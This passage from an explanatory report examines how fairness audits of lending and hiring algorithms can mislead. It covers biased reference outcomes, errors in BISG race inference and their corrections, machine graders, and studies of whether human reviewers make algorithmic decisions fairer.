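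A US lender can't legally use race or gender in lending decisions, because that is disparate treatment. But leaving them out can produce a price gap that doesn't reflect creditworthiness, such as overcharging women, and this may be unlawful disparate impact. Using gender to correct the overcharging would break the law more plainly. A lender could look for a permitted variable that closes the gap, but Coots and colleagues don't know what it would be.

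The test covers loan prices but not approvals. If the platform had refused a random half of its Black applicants and priced the other half's loans correctly, the returns would have shown no bias. The test also depends on the platform's estimates of race and gender, made from names and addresses, because lenders are not allowed to ask for this information on most loans other than mortgages. Finally, it assumes the lender could have foreseen the realised returns. Three-year loans from 2019 ran through the pandemic, and some of the gap may come from who lost work or received government support, which no model could have predicted.

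Coots and colleagues count the test as successful if it finds a gap that arises because a lender overcharges people who are unlikely to shop around. US courts have rejected "market forces" as an excuse for unequal loan prices.

### Past lenders' decisions in credit scores

Credit scores mostly summarize earlier repayment, and auditors often treat them as objective. Bhutta and colleagues, for example, compared mortgage applicants with similar scores. But the same score can mean different things for different groups.

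In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people and 47 per cent of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years. Scores therefore understate Black borrowers' risk, as the platform's model did. Yet among people who didn't fall that far behind in those four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than white people's. Calibration and equal error rates conflict here too, since the scores are too generous to Black borrowers by the first standard and too harsh by the second. An auditor with accurate labels still has to choose between them.

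Credit scores also predict default less accurately for some groups. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used score was 7 per cent less accurate for minority mortgage applicants than for others by one common measure, and 18 per cent less accurate by another. For the poorest quarter of applicants, the shortfalls on the same measures were 9 and 16 per cent.

Noise of this kind can keep people from getting loans even if it doesn't make a group look riskier on average. Suppose two groups each contain 50 people with a 5 per cent risk of default and 50 with a 17 per cent risk, and a lender accepts anyone below 10 per cent. In group A the score separates the low-risk people from the high-risk people, so 50 get loans. In group B it can't, so everyone is given the group's average risk of 11 per cent and nobody gets a loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone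 would shrink the gaps in mortgage approvals by up to half.

A better algorithm wouldn't achieve this. Blattner and Nelson tried training separate models for each group and giving minorities more weight, but neither helped much. About half of the difference in accuracy came from what was in people's credit files, such as the number and age of their loans. Much of that depends on earlier lenders' decisions. If banks turn someone down at 22, that person will have a thinner file at 30, and a lender who relies on the file will be less sure whether they will repay, even if no one at the bank is prejudiced.

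People also affect which missed payments end up in a credit file. Some lenders don't report to the main credit bureaus, and disadvantaged borrowers may use them more. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, notes that young adults' first delinquencies are typically on smaller items, such as phone or utility bills that have gone to debt collectors. Whether a late phone bill goes to collectors depends partly on the phone company. These decisions are small, but they make "defaulted" on a credit file a less direct record than the lender's own payment records.

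### Supervisors' ratings

Records of job performance usually come from supervisors. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Each year, supervisors gave every employee two ratings from 1 to 3, one for current job performance and one for future potential.

Women got higher performance ratings than men and were 7.4 per cent more likely to get the top rating. But they were 28 per cent less likely to get the top rating for potential, and 13 per cent less likely to be promoted in a given year. Differences in rated potential accounted for about half of the promotion gap.

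The supervisors' forecasts were too low for women. Women later got higher performance ratings than men with the same earlier performance and potential ratings, and they were less likely to leave the company. Even so, supervisors underrated women's potential again the following year.

Since average outcomes can mislead, Benson and colleagues also looked at marginal promotions, where someone was promoted only because a position was available. They could estimate how these people performed because the number of openings varied over time and between roles. The women performed better than the men, so the company seems to have held women to a higher standard.

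Part of the reason may be that men were more likely to quit when the company passed them over. Supervisors knew this, and seem to have given men higher potential ratings to keep them. Benson and colleagues name stereotyping as the other mechanism in the published version of the paper. An auditor who used "high potential" or "promoted" as the correct answer would mistake the effects of stereotyping and of efforts to retain men for merit.

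They treat performance ratings as more trustworthy than potential ratings, although the same supervisors gave both. There is some support for this, since performance ratings cover past results such as sales targets and stock lost to theft, and women also outperformed men among sales workers, for whom the company had detailed figures. If supervisors underrated women's performance too, the true gap between women's potential and their ratings would be even larger. But the figures for sales workers can't show whether ratings were fair in jobs where output isn't measured.

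The problem may be smaller at other companies. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (2026) covers 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesaler. Men got higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the differences were small to negligible, and ratings had a similar relationship to promotion for men and women. An auditor therefore can't apply a correction from the retail chain to other companies.

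Biased ratings can still contain useful information. At the retail chain, ratings of potential helped predict later performance even after accounting for current performance. Benson and colleagues calculate that ignoring the potential ratings would nearly close the promotion gap, but the people promoted would perform worse. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would do better on both counts, at least until supervisors noticed and marked women down to compensate.

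### Choosing the wrong outcome

Even an accurate record may measure the wrong thing. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that human bias can enter an algorithm through the choice of what it should predict. Bias can enter an audit in the same way, through the choice of which outcome to use as the reference.

The best-known case comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The software predicted what each patient would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. Because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, an auditor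 who used costs as the labels would have found little wrong with it. The bias became visible only when the predictions were compared with measures of illness.

Employers face the same risk if they judge people by how long they stay in a job that managers make unpleasant for one group.

### Which outcomes depend least on people

The table lists some common outcomes, roughly from the most independent of human judgement to the least.

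| Outcome | How people still affect it |
|---|---|
| Payments on a loan | Lenders choose who gets one and at what price, and how to treat late payers |
| Sales or other counted output | Managers choose whom to hire, and who gets the best shifts or clients |
| Default on a credit file | Earlier lenders shaped the file, and some firms don't report |
| Performance rating | A supervisor gives it |
| Promotion or rated potential | A supervisor makes a forecast, sometimes in order to keep someone |

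Repayment is clearly a better reference than loan officers' opinions for checking whether a lender's prices are fair. It is better for checking approvals only if the auditor can infer something about how rejected applicants would have repaid, which is much easier at a lender that accepts most applicants than at one that accepts few.

Performance ratings are a smaller improvement on recruiters' judgements. A supervisor has seen the person work but may share the recruiter's prejudices. An employer that has sales figures should use those instead, after checking whether men and women worked comparable shifts.

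## How accurate are the tools auditors use to measure bias?

Even with perfect repayment records, an auditor can't compare groups without knowing which group each borrower belongs to. US law generally stops lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications, and many job applicants' files don't record it either. Auditors work around this with formulas that infer race, voluntary questionnaires, and invented applicants whose names suggest a race. When the evidence is text, they may also have software grade it. People built all of these tools, and errors in the tools can hide or exaggerate a disparity.

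### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The standard US race proxy is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / Σ P(r | surname) × P(place | r),

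where the sum runs over all racial groups r. Census tables supply both ingredients, which are the racial mix of people with each surname and the share of each group's members who live in each place.

Suppose 45 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 55 per cent are white. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to four in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching neighbourhood rate gives 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 for Black and 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for white, so the estimated probability that this person is Black is 1.8/2.35, or about 77 per cent. If the two neighbourhood rates were swapped, the estimate would be about 17 per cent.

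Multiplying is valid only if, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues note that this assumption often fails, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. The census tables also have gaps. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

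Regulators have nevertheless relied heavily on the BISG formula. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) recounts that it was part of the basis for a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial. Federal agencies have since retreated from this kind of case. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had done the same, and in October two organisations sued the CFPB for weakening its fair-lending rules (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Researchers and companies still use BISG.

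### Whom the formula misses

Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They gave each voter the most probable label. Their counts imply these rates:

| Voter's own answer | Correct label | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% |

A surname is weak evidence of whether an American is Black. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) lists the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, such as Williams, Johnson and Smith. Only one of them, Jackson, belongs mostly to Black people. The formula therefore relies heavily on the address and tends to miss Black people who live in richer, whiter areas.

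Greenwald and colleagues compared BISG's racial labels with the answers of small business owners who had borrowed through the Paycheck Protection Program. BISG found just under half of the Black owners, and nearly two-thirds of the owners it labelled Black were not Black. Of all the owners who were Black or were labelled Black, 26 per cent were both, 28 per cent were Black but not labelled Black, and 46 per cent were labelled Black but were not. Some of these errors arose because they drew each label at random, so that someone with a 20 per cent probability of being Black had a 20 per cent chance of that label. This keeps the totals roughly right but mislabels more individuals than giving each person the most likely label.

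*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared six ways of labelling individuals by race on 267,212 loans from the same programme. All six overcounted white owners and undercounted Black owners. The worst was the name-only classifier NamePrism, which put the Black share of owners at 3 per cent when it was 24 per cent.

### One race each, or probabilities as weights

An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each person a single race, or can count someone with a 70 per cent probability of belonging to group A as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

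Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use an example of two neighbourhoods in *Fairness Under Unawareness* to show how assignment can go wrong. The richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. Their lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The second row below adds a different lender, who ignores neighbourhoods and approves 80 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B.

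| Lender's rule | True gap | Gap with one race each | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve by neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approve by race | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

Assignment makes the first lender appear to reject everyone in group B, because it relabels B's successful applicants as A and A's unsuccessful ones as B. Weighting measures that lender's gap exactly. But an auditor using either method would barely detect the lender that discriminates by race.

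Chen and colleagues prove that weighting gives the right answer if, among people with the same proxy information, race is unrelated to the decision. This condition is quite plausible for an algorithm that decides by postcode. It fails for a loan officer who treats two neighbours differently because one of them is Black, the case an auditor would most like to catch.

On about 17 million real mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy for race, assigning each applicant to a single race exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race understated the gaps. Requiring more certainty before assigning a race made the exaggeration worse. With a cut-off of 90 per cent, the auditor has to discard 63 per cent of applicants, and the Black applicants who remain live in heavily Black areas,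 where approval rates are lower.

Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG missed much of the racial gap in small business lending. Among applications made through Lendio, the approval gap between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points when they inferred race with BISG. It was 2.3 points when they inferred race from LinkedIn photographs, a method that had matched owners' own answers much better. They suggest that lenders favour applicants whom BISG rates as likely to be Black, because regulators use BISG to assess lenders. That may explain part of the difference, but BISG would understate the gap even without such behaviour. In their model of lenders under no regulation, the true gap is still about 25 per cent larger than the one BISG shows.

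The understatement was larger for traditional lenders than for fintechs, so it affects comparisons of people with algorithms. Howell and colleagues relied mostly on inferred race when they compared automated lenders with small banks, so the real difference may be larger than they measured.

Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions in a single dataset. They assigned each of the North Carolina voters the average car insurance premium for people of their age and sex in their ZIP code. Using the race voters reported themselves, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. About 22 per cent of the people the formula labelled Black were white, and 11 per cent of those it labelled white were Black. These errors alone would shrink the gap to $1.71. But the formula's labels depend partly on ZIP code, and so do premiums, which raised the measured gap to $3.42. The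 measured gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were slightly too small.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) points out that under realistic assumptions neither method converges on the true gap as the sample grows, so collecting more data won't help. More accurate labels don't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the gap either. By most overall measures, the version with first names was the best of the six methods at labelling individuals. But when Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez used it to compare how often each group borrowed from fintechs, it overstated the gap between Hispanic and white owners by over 40 per cent and reversed the one between Black and Hispanic owners.

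### Correcting the estimate

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction called BIRDiE, which compares people with different surnames in the same place. Take the lender who approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black ones. Suppose that in one neighbourhood 20 per cent of applicants with one surname are Black, and 60 per cent of those with another. The lender will approve 76 per cent of the first group and 68 per cent of the second. Dividing the 8-point difference in approvals by the 40-point difference in racial mix gives the true gap of 20 points. BIRDiE is more elaborate but relies on the same idea.

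The method assumes that a surname affects the outcome only through race, once the analyst has allowed for location and other recorded facts. In a test on party registration in North Carolina, the method cut BISG's error by up to 84 per cent. On the small business loans, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that it came within a few percentage points of the true gaps among white, Black and Hispanic owners, but was less accurate when one of the groups was Asian. They blame the assumption, because Asian surnames often reveal a family's country of origin, and people from different countries have very different economic outcomes.

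An easier check is to run the audit twice, once with weights and once with single labels, as Coots and colleagues did in their audit of a fintech company's profits. The two methods gave similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but both methods can understate a gap at the same time, and the researchers warn that the true disparities may be larger.

### Applicants who don't state their race

Asking people avoids these errors, but only for those who answer. About 60 per cent of the pymetrics applicants have no recorded race. Some of them probably preferred not to say, but employers also decide whether pymetrics may collect the information. The data contain no names, so Bommasani and colleagues couldn't use a proxy, and they had to leave out every position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

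Missing data on race can hide a gap even if the people who state their race are typical. Suppose an algorithm selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, and the difference is statistically significant (z = 2.12). If only 40 people in each group state their race, and the algorithm selected 24 of those white applicants and 18 of those Black applicants, the ratio is the same but z falls to 1.34. The difference is no longer significant, so the auditor reports no adverse impact.

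Volunteers may not be typical, though. If the Black applicants who answer are stronger than average, and the algorithm selected 22 of the 40, the ratio rises to 0.92 and the tool passes. If they are weaker than average, the audit exaggerates the gap. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite research showing that people's willingness to state their race correlates with their economic outcomes, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the missing applicants resemble the others. Mortgage lenders have the same problem on a smaller scale. They must report race, but applicants may decline to give it, and *STRATA* (2025) notes that a substantial share of records lack it.

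### Names in test applications

In a correspondence experiment, researchers choose names to signal each applicant's race, but they don't know whether recruiters notice the signal. If the names are unclear, the experiment understates discrimination. For example, if a quarter of recruiters miss the signal, a true gap of 4 percentage points between applications that recruiters read as Black and as white will be measured as 3.

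Common surnames are too ambiguous to signal race clearly, so researchers use distinctive first names, but these are unusual. Greenwald and colleagues looked for seven well-known distinctively Black first names, including Deshawn and Shanice, in the list of 4,250 first names that race proxies commonly use, and found only two. A recruiter may not learn that an applicant called Michael Johnson is Black until the interview, unless his address or college suggests it. An experiment with distinctive names measures how employers treat people with such names, and probably exaggerates the penalty that names impose on Black applicants as a whole.

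Software can also fail to recognise the race a name suggests. NamePrism's developers trained it on 74 million names with known nationalities, but it scored only about 0.2 for Black people in Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's test. The score combines the share of Black people it identified with the share of its "Black" labels that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. NamePrism began as a classifier of nationalities, and a language model may recognise race from American names much better. An auditor can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess the race each name suggests. If it can't, a finding that names made no difference provides little evidence of how it would treat applicants whose race it could recognise.

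Names can also signal more than race. If a model associates a distinctively Black name with a poorer background and marks the applicant down for that, the auditor will report a racial gap that partly reflects class. If it associates the same name with youth, and favours younger applicants as Bone and colleagues' models did, that advantage could hide a racial penalty. One remedy is to use many names for each race and check whether the results vary among them, as Kline and colleagues did with employers. Giving every applicant a graduation date should also stop the model from inferring age from the name.

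### When a machine does the grading

Some audits need labels for text, such as whether a chatbot's reply is hostile or a reference letter is lukewarm. Having people read thousands of texts is expensive, so auditors may use a classifier or a language model to label them. Labeling errors that affect every group equally mostly make differences between groups harder to detect, but errors that depend on whom the text is about or who wrote it are worse.

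*MortarBench* provides direct evidence that this happens. People's names swayed the models in the paper, so an auditor who used those models to count "foreign" transfers would exaggerate the difference between groups.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) measured the opposite effect in 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts that a small language model had labelled as remote or not. The model rarely labelled other jobs as remote, but it missed 55 per cent of the remote ones. The jobs it missed were better paid, because it tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long advert, and long adverts are usually for better jobs. As a result, the estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9 per cent instead of about 15.

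The usual way to check a grader is to read some of the texts it flagged and count how many were flagged correctly. Farahat's labeller would have passed that check, and a grader that hides a gap between groups in a bias audit could pass it too. Suppose a chatbot sends 50 hostile replies to group A, mostly blunt insults, and 100 to group B, mostly polite condescension. If the grader catches 80 per cent of the hostile replies to group A but only 40 per cent of those to group B, it will flag 40 in each group. Even if every flag is correct, the audit will miss that group B received twice as many hostile replies.

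To find such errors, people need to read some of the texts from each group that the grader didn't flag, without seeing the result that the audit will compare. In Farahat's study, a reader who could see the salaries seemed to let them influence the labels, though the evidence was only suggestive. The same kind of sample can show whether a grader marks down texts written in a dialect, if some of the readers speak it.

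### Users against a toxicity classifier

Checking a grader against people assumes that people are right. That is reasonable when the question is whether a job is remote, because the advert states the answer. Whether a comment is offensive is more a matter of opinion. Perspective API is a classifier that publishers use to score how toxic comments are. Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford built IndieLabel, which lets ordinary users audit Perspective API using their own judgement as the reference standard.

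According to Stanford HAI, an IndieLabel user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", with extra examples close to the borderline. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a model to predict how that user would rate a much larger set. The user then picks a topic, looks at where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings, and reports the worst cases to the developer. Because the predictions also come from a human-built tool, the user should read the comments before reporting a disagreement.

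Seventeen people without technical training audited Perspective and found the same sorts of problem as earlier expert audits, along with some new ones. Perspective flagged too many comments about sensitive topics such as race, and too many that used slurs the targeted communities have reclaimed.

The effect of this error depends on how an auditor uses Perspective. If the auditor wants to know which communities post the most abuse, the error will exaggerate the differences, because people who discuss racism or use reclaimed words will look more abusive than they are. If the auditor treats Perspective's labels as correct when testing a moderation system, the error will hide a disparity, because a system that wrongly deletes these people's comments will appear accurate.

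The users also disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. More ratings would show how many people hold each view, but not which view the classifier should follow. Lam wants developers to make that choice explicitly. Stanford HAI suggests that a large company could have its system for rating job applicants audited in the same way. The company would first have to decide whether the reference should be the judgement of its recruiters, its current staff or the applicants.

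## Does human review make an algorithm's decisions fairer?

Laws and firms also rely on human judgement in individual cases by having a person check an algorithm's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the law names only one psychological bias that might interfere with this oversight, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A reviewer who decides whether to accept a recommendation uses their own judgement as the reference standard for that case. Human review makes decisions fairer only if reviewers correct biased advice more than they make fair advice unfair.

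### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the effect of human review with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant performed, including those nobody chose, which employers and lenders don't know.

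They trained two kinds of model to predict these results. The "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, either hiring one to do sums or lending to one. About a third had no advice, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. The instructions told them which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

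The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the two models equally and rated them equally fair, but they didn't follow either model much. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so they behaved roughly as if they followed the advice in one case out of ten and chose at random in the rest.

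Without advice, the professionals favoured women, mainly because of the human resources staff. This preference disappeared with advice from the fair model and, according to the conference paper, became a preference for men with advice from the generic model. The detailed analysis in the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is more cautious. It reports that the bias against men shrank on average and reversed only among male professionals.

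The results for nationality were worse. The generic model made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. The fair model didn't help Italians either, because German professionals kept preferring Germans. In general, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices as much with advice as without it.

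Ignoring the advice also cost lenders money. Those who chose for themselves got back about 109 points on a loan of 100, no better than choosing at random, while following the generic model would have returned about 120. The models were trained on these same applicants, so their advice would probably have been less valuable for new ones.

### A fair tool and a biased reviewer

A tool that ignores an attribute gives the reviewer no evidence about it, which may be why the fair model left the preference for Germans in place. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) make the general argument in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. Suppose a reviewer expects men to average 65 on a test and women to average 55, although both groups really average 60. A tool that ignores gender predicts 60 for everyone. This is consistent with the reviewer's belief, so he or she keeps rating women 10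 points lower. A tool that reported separate averages, 60 for men and 60 for women, would contradict that belief.

They also ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants guessed people's scores on a maths test, with the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When the averages pooled men and women, participants guessed that men had done better, although women had actually scored higher. When men and women had separate averages, the gap in the guesses disappeared. An auditor who looked only at the averages would have preferred the pooled ones, because the separate ones differed by gender.

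The result depends on how the groups are compared. For men and women of the same age and education, participants made similar guesses with the pooled averages but rated women higher with the separate ones. The theory also fits only half of the Joint Research Centre's results, because advice that ignored gender was enough to remove the professionals' preference for women.

Reviewers can also respond to the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary findings that high AI scores helped male candidates more than female ones. A tool that gives men and women identical scores could therefore still widen the hiring gap between them.

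### Advice with a racial preference

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), people followed the advice far more closely. The researchers recruited 575 US residents online, of whom 528 provided usable data, to screen résumés for 16 jobs, half well paid and half badly paid. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four had résumés of similar quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him therefore had to pick both candidates from one group and one from the other.

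The researchers simulated the advice. Moderately biased advice favoured a group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white candidates. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table covers the well-paid jobs.

| Advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
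| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

For badly paid jobs, participants went along with severely biased advice about 85 per cent of the time. By the same rough calculation used for the Joint Research Centre's professionals, they behaved as if they followed severely biased advice in two-thirds to four-fifths of cases, compared with one in ten for the professionals.

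The close match between the candidates probably explains part of this. Someone who sees no difference between four résumés loses nothing by following the advice. The effect might be smaller if the advice favoured visibly weaker candidates. But many real applicants are closely matched too, and using race to break every tie is still discriminatory.

The most promising intervention was an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took the test before screening made choices that went against stereotypes about 13 per cent more often than those who took it afterwards. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also applied to stereotyped choices in general, so it isn't good evidence that the test helps people resist biased advice.

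Distrusting the advice helped only sometimes. Participants who considered the advice unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when severe bias matched common stereotypes, and by 49 when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest also teaching people to recognise unfamiliar kinds of bias, but they didn't test this. The explicit warning failed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which suggests that telling reviewers about a bias won't be enough.

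### Recruiters on a Danish job site

A study of real recruiting had a more encouraging result. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, the site has first offered them a list of 100 candidates that an algorithm recommends. They can check or skip the list, then search for themselves. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

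Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these jobs. Kaya works for Jobindex. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted. For the algorithm alone, they assumed that Jobindex would contact the same number of candidates for each job as the recruiters did, taking them from the top of the algorithm's ranking.

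| How Jobindex chose candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| Their picks from the list | 0.79 |
| Their picks from later searches | 0.88 |

The combination was more balanced than either the algorithm or the recruiters alone. Averaging scores of 0.70 and 0.81 can't produce 0.85, so something else must have changed. Kaya and Bogers think looking at the list improved the recruiters' later searches.

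But recruiters chose which jobs to check the list for, and those jobs seem to have been different to begin with. The algorithm's own ratio was 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters checked the list, which implies about 0.68 on the jobs where they didn't. This 0.03 difference is unrelated to how recruiters used the list, and it makes up most of the 0.04 by which recruiters who checked the list beat those who didn't. The evidence that the list improved recruiters' searches is therefore weak.

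The evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm is better, because it comes from the same jobs. Where recruiters checked the algorithm's list, the ratio rose from 0.71 for its top candidates to 0.79 for the recruiters' picks. More balanced selections didn't get fewer positive replies from candidates. The reason recruiters who couldn't see gender chose more women is less clear. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned an old bias from the years when recruiters saw names and photos, and today's recruiters may not share it.

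Like other simple comparisons of selection rates, these ratios do not account for qualifications. In Jobindex's database, 81 per cent of electricians are men, so if it has many vacancies for electricians, contacting suitable people will produce a ratio below 1 even without bias. The averages also hide large differences between fields, with ratios ranging from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing.

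### Why the results differ

The quality of the advice doesn't explain why people followed it in one experiment and not in the other. The Joint Research Centre's professionals ignored advice that would have earned them more, while Wilson and colleagues' participants followed advice that contained no information about merit. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because participants who had hired people before were no better at resisting the bias.

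The task probably matters more. Apart from the advice, Wilson and colleagues' participants had little information that distinguished the candidates. The professionals had just stated which types of applicant they preferred, and they saw applicants who differed in age, education and income. At Jobindex, recruiters could search for people the algorithm had left out. A reviewer who can only approve or reject its recommendations can't do that. But none of the studies varied these features one at a time.

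Reviewers in real jobs may also know things that the tool doesn't. The strongest evidence for this comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether social workers could see a risk score for 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. The score predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate.

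Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent without increasing investigations. Workers with the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, whom workers without it investigated at unusually high rates. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these reductions weren't statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the children were Black.

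Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score also did better than the score would have alone, both at protecting children and at treating groups equally. This estimate is less certain than the experimental results because they could not let the algorithm decide real cases. Their method is still useful for lending and hiring because it compares the whole process with and without the tool, and judges the results by hospital records, which neither the tool nor the social workers produced.

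### Auditing the whole process

An audit of the tool alone can overstate or understate the bias in the decisions people make with it. At Jobindex, the algorithm's ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, but the recruiters who used it reached 0.85, which passes. The Joint Research Centre's fair model would pass a test for discrimination by nationality, but German professionals who used it still favoured Germans.

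The data protection authority for EU institutions (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An auditor can't establish this by checking that an employer has appointed a reviewer. The auditor needs to compare the final decisions with what they would have been without the reviewer.

A reviewer's overrides can reflect the reviewer's bias as well as the tool's mistakes, so counting them can give a misleading measure of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool recommends 50 men and 50 women for interview, and 10 of each are poor choices. A reviewer who doubts women's ability rejects 15 of the women, 8 of whom are poor choices, and 6 of the men, all of whom are poor choices. An auditor who counts every override as an error by the tool will report an error rate of 30 per cent for women and 12 per cent for men, when the true rate is 20 per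 cent for both. If the vendor retrains the tool on the overrides, it will learn to recommend fewer women.

The Joint Research Centre's professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues want reviewers' feedback to help improve AI systems, but also want the overrides checked for bias. Some overrides are just bad judgement, as when managers overruled a job test and made worse hires. Overrides also do not always differ by group. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research that found such differences, but reports no sign in child welfare that workers' willingness to follow a tool's recommendations made racial disparities worse.

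Accepted recommendations are no more reliable as a record. Without advice, Wilson and colleagues' participants favoured white candidates 49 per cent of the time. When they received moderately biased advice that favoured white candidates 74 per cent of the time, they did so 75 per cent of the time. An auditor who had only their final choices might conclude that human reviewers had independently confirmed the tool's judgement.

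## Should an algorithm be judged against the people it replaces?

An auditor who has compared an employer's decisions with and without a tool still has to decide how small the gap between groups should be. One standard requires the tool to leave a smaller gap than the people who decide now. Another requires equal selection rates or equal error rates, no matter how large a gap those people leave. A third requires the tool to be no worse than the least discriminatory alternative, which is the option with the smallest gap among those that work about as well and that the employer could realistically use.

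Suppose 400 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for 231 interview places at an employer. A vendor offers a tool to replace the recruiters, and could also supply a version that ignores employment gaps.

| | Interviews for A | Interviews for B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 140 | 91 | 0.65 |
| Tool | 132 | 99 | 0.75 |
| Version without employment gaps | 126 | 105 | 0.83 |

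The tool beats the human baseline but fails the four-fifths rule. To check its error rates, the auditor has to know who is qualified. Suppose 160 people from A and 120 from B are qualified, and the tool selects only from among them. It then misses 17.5 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group, so its error rates are equal across the two groups.

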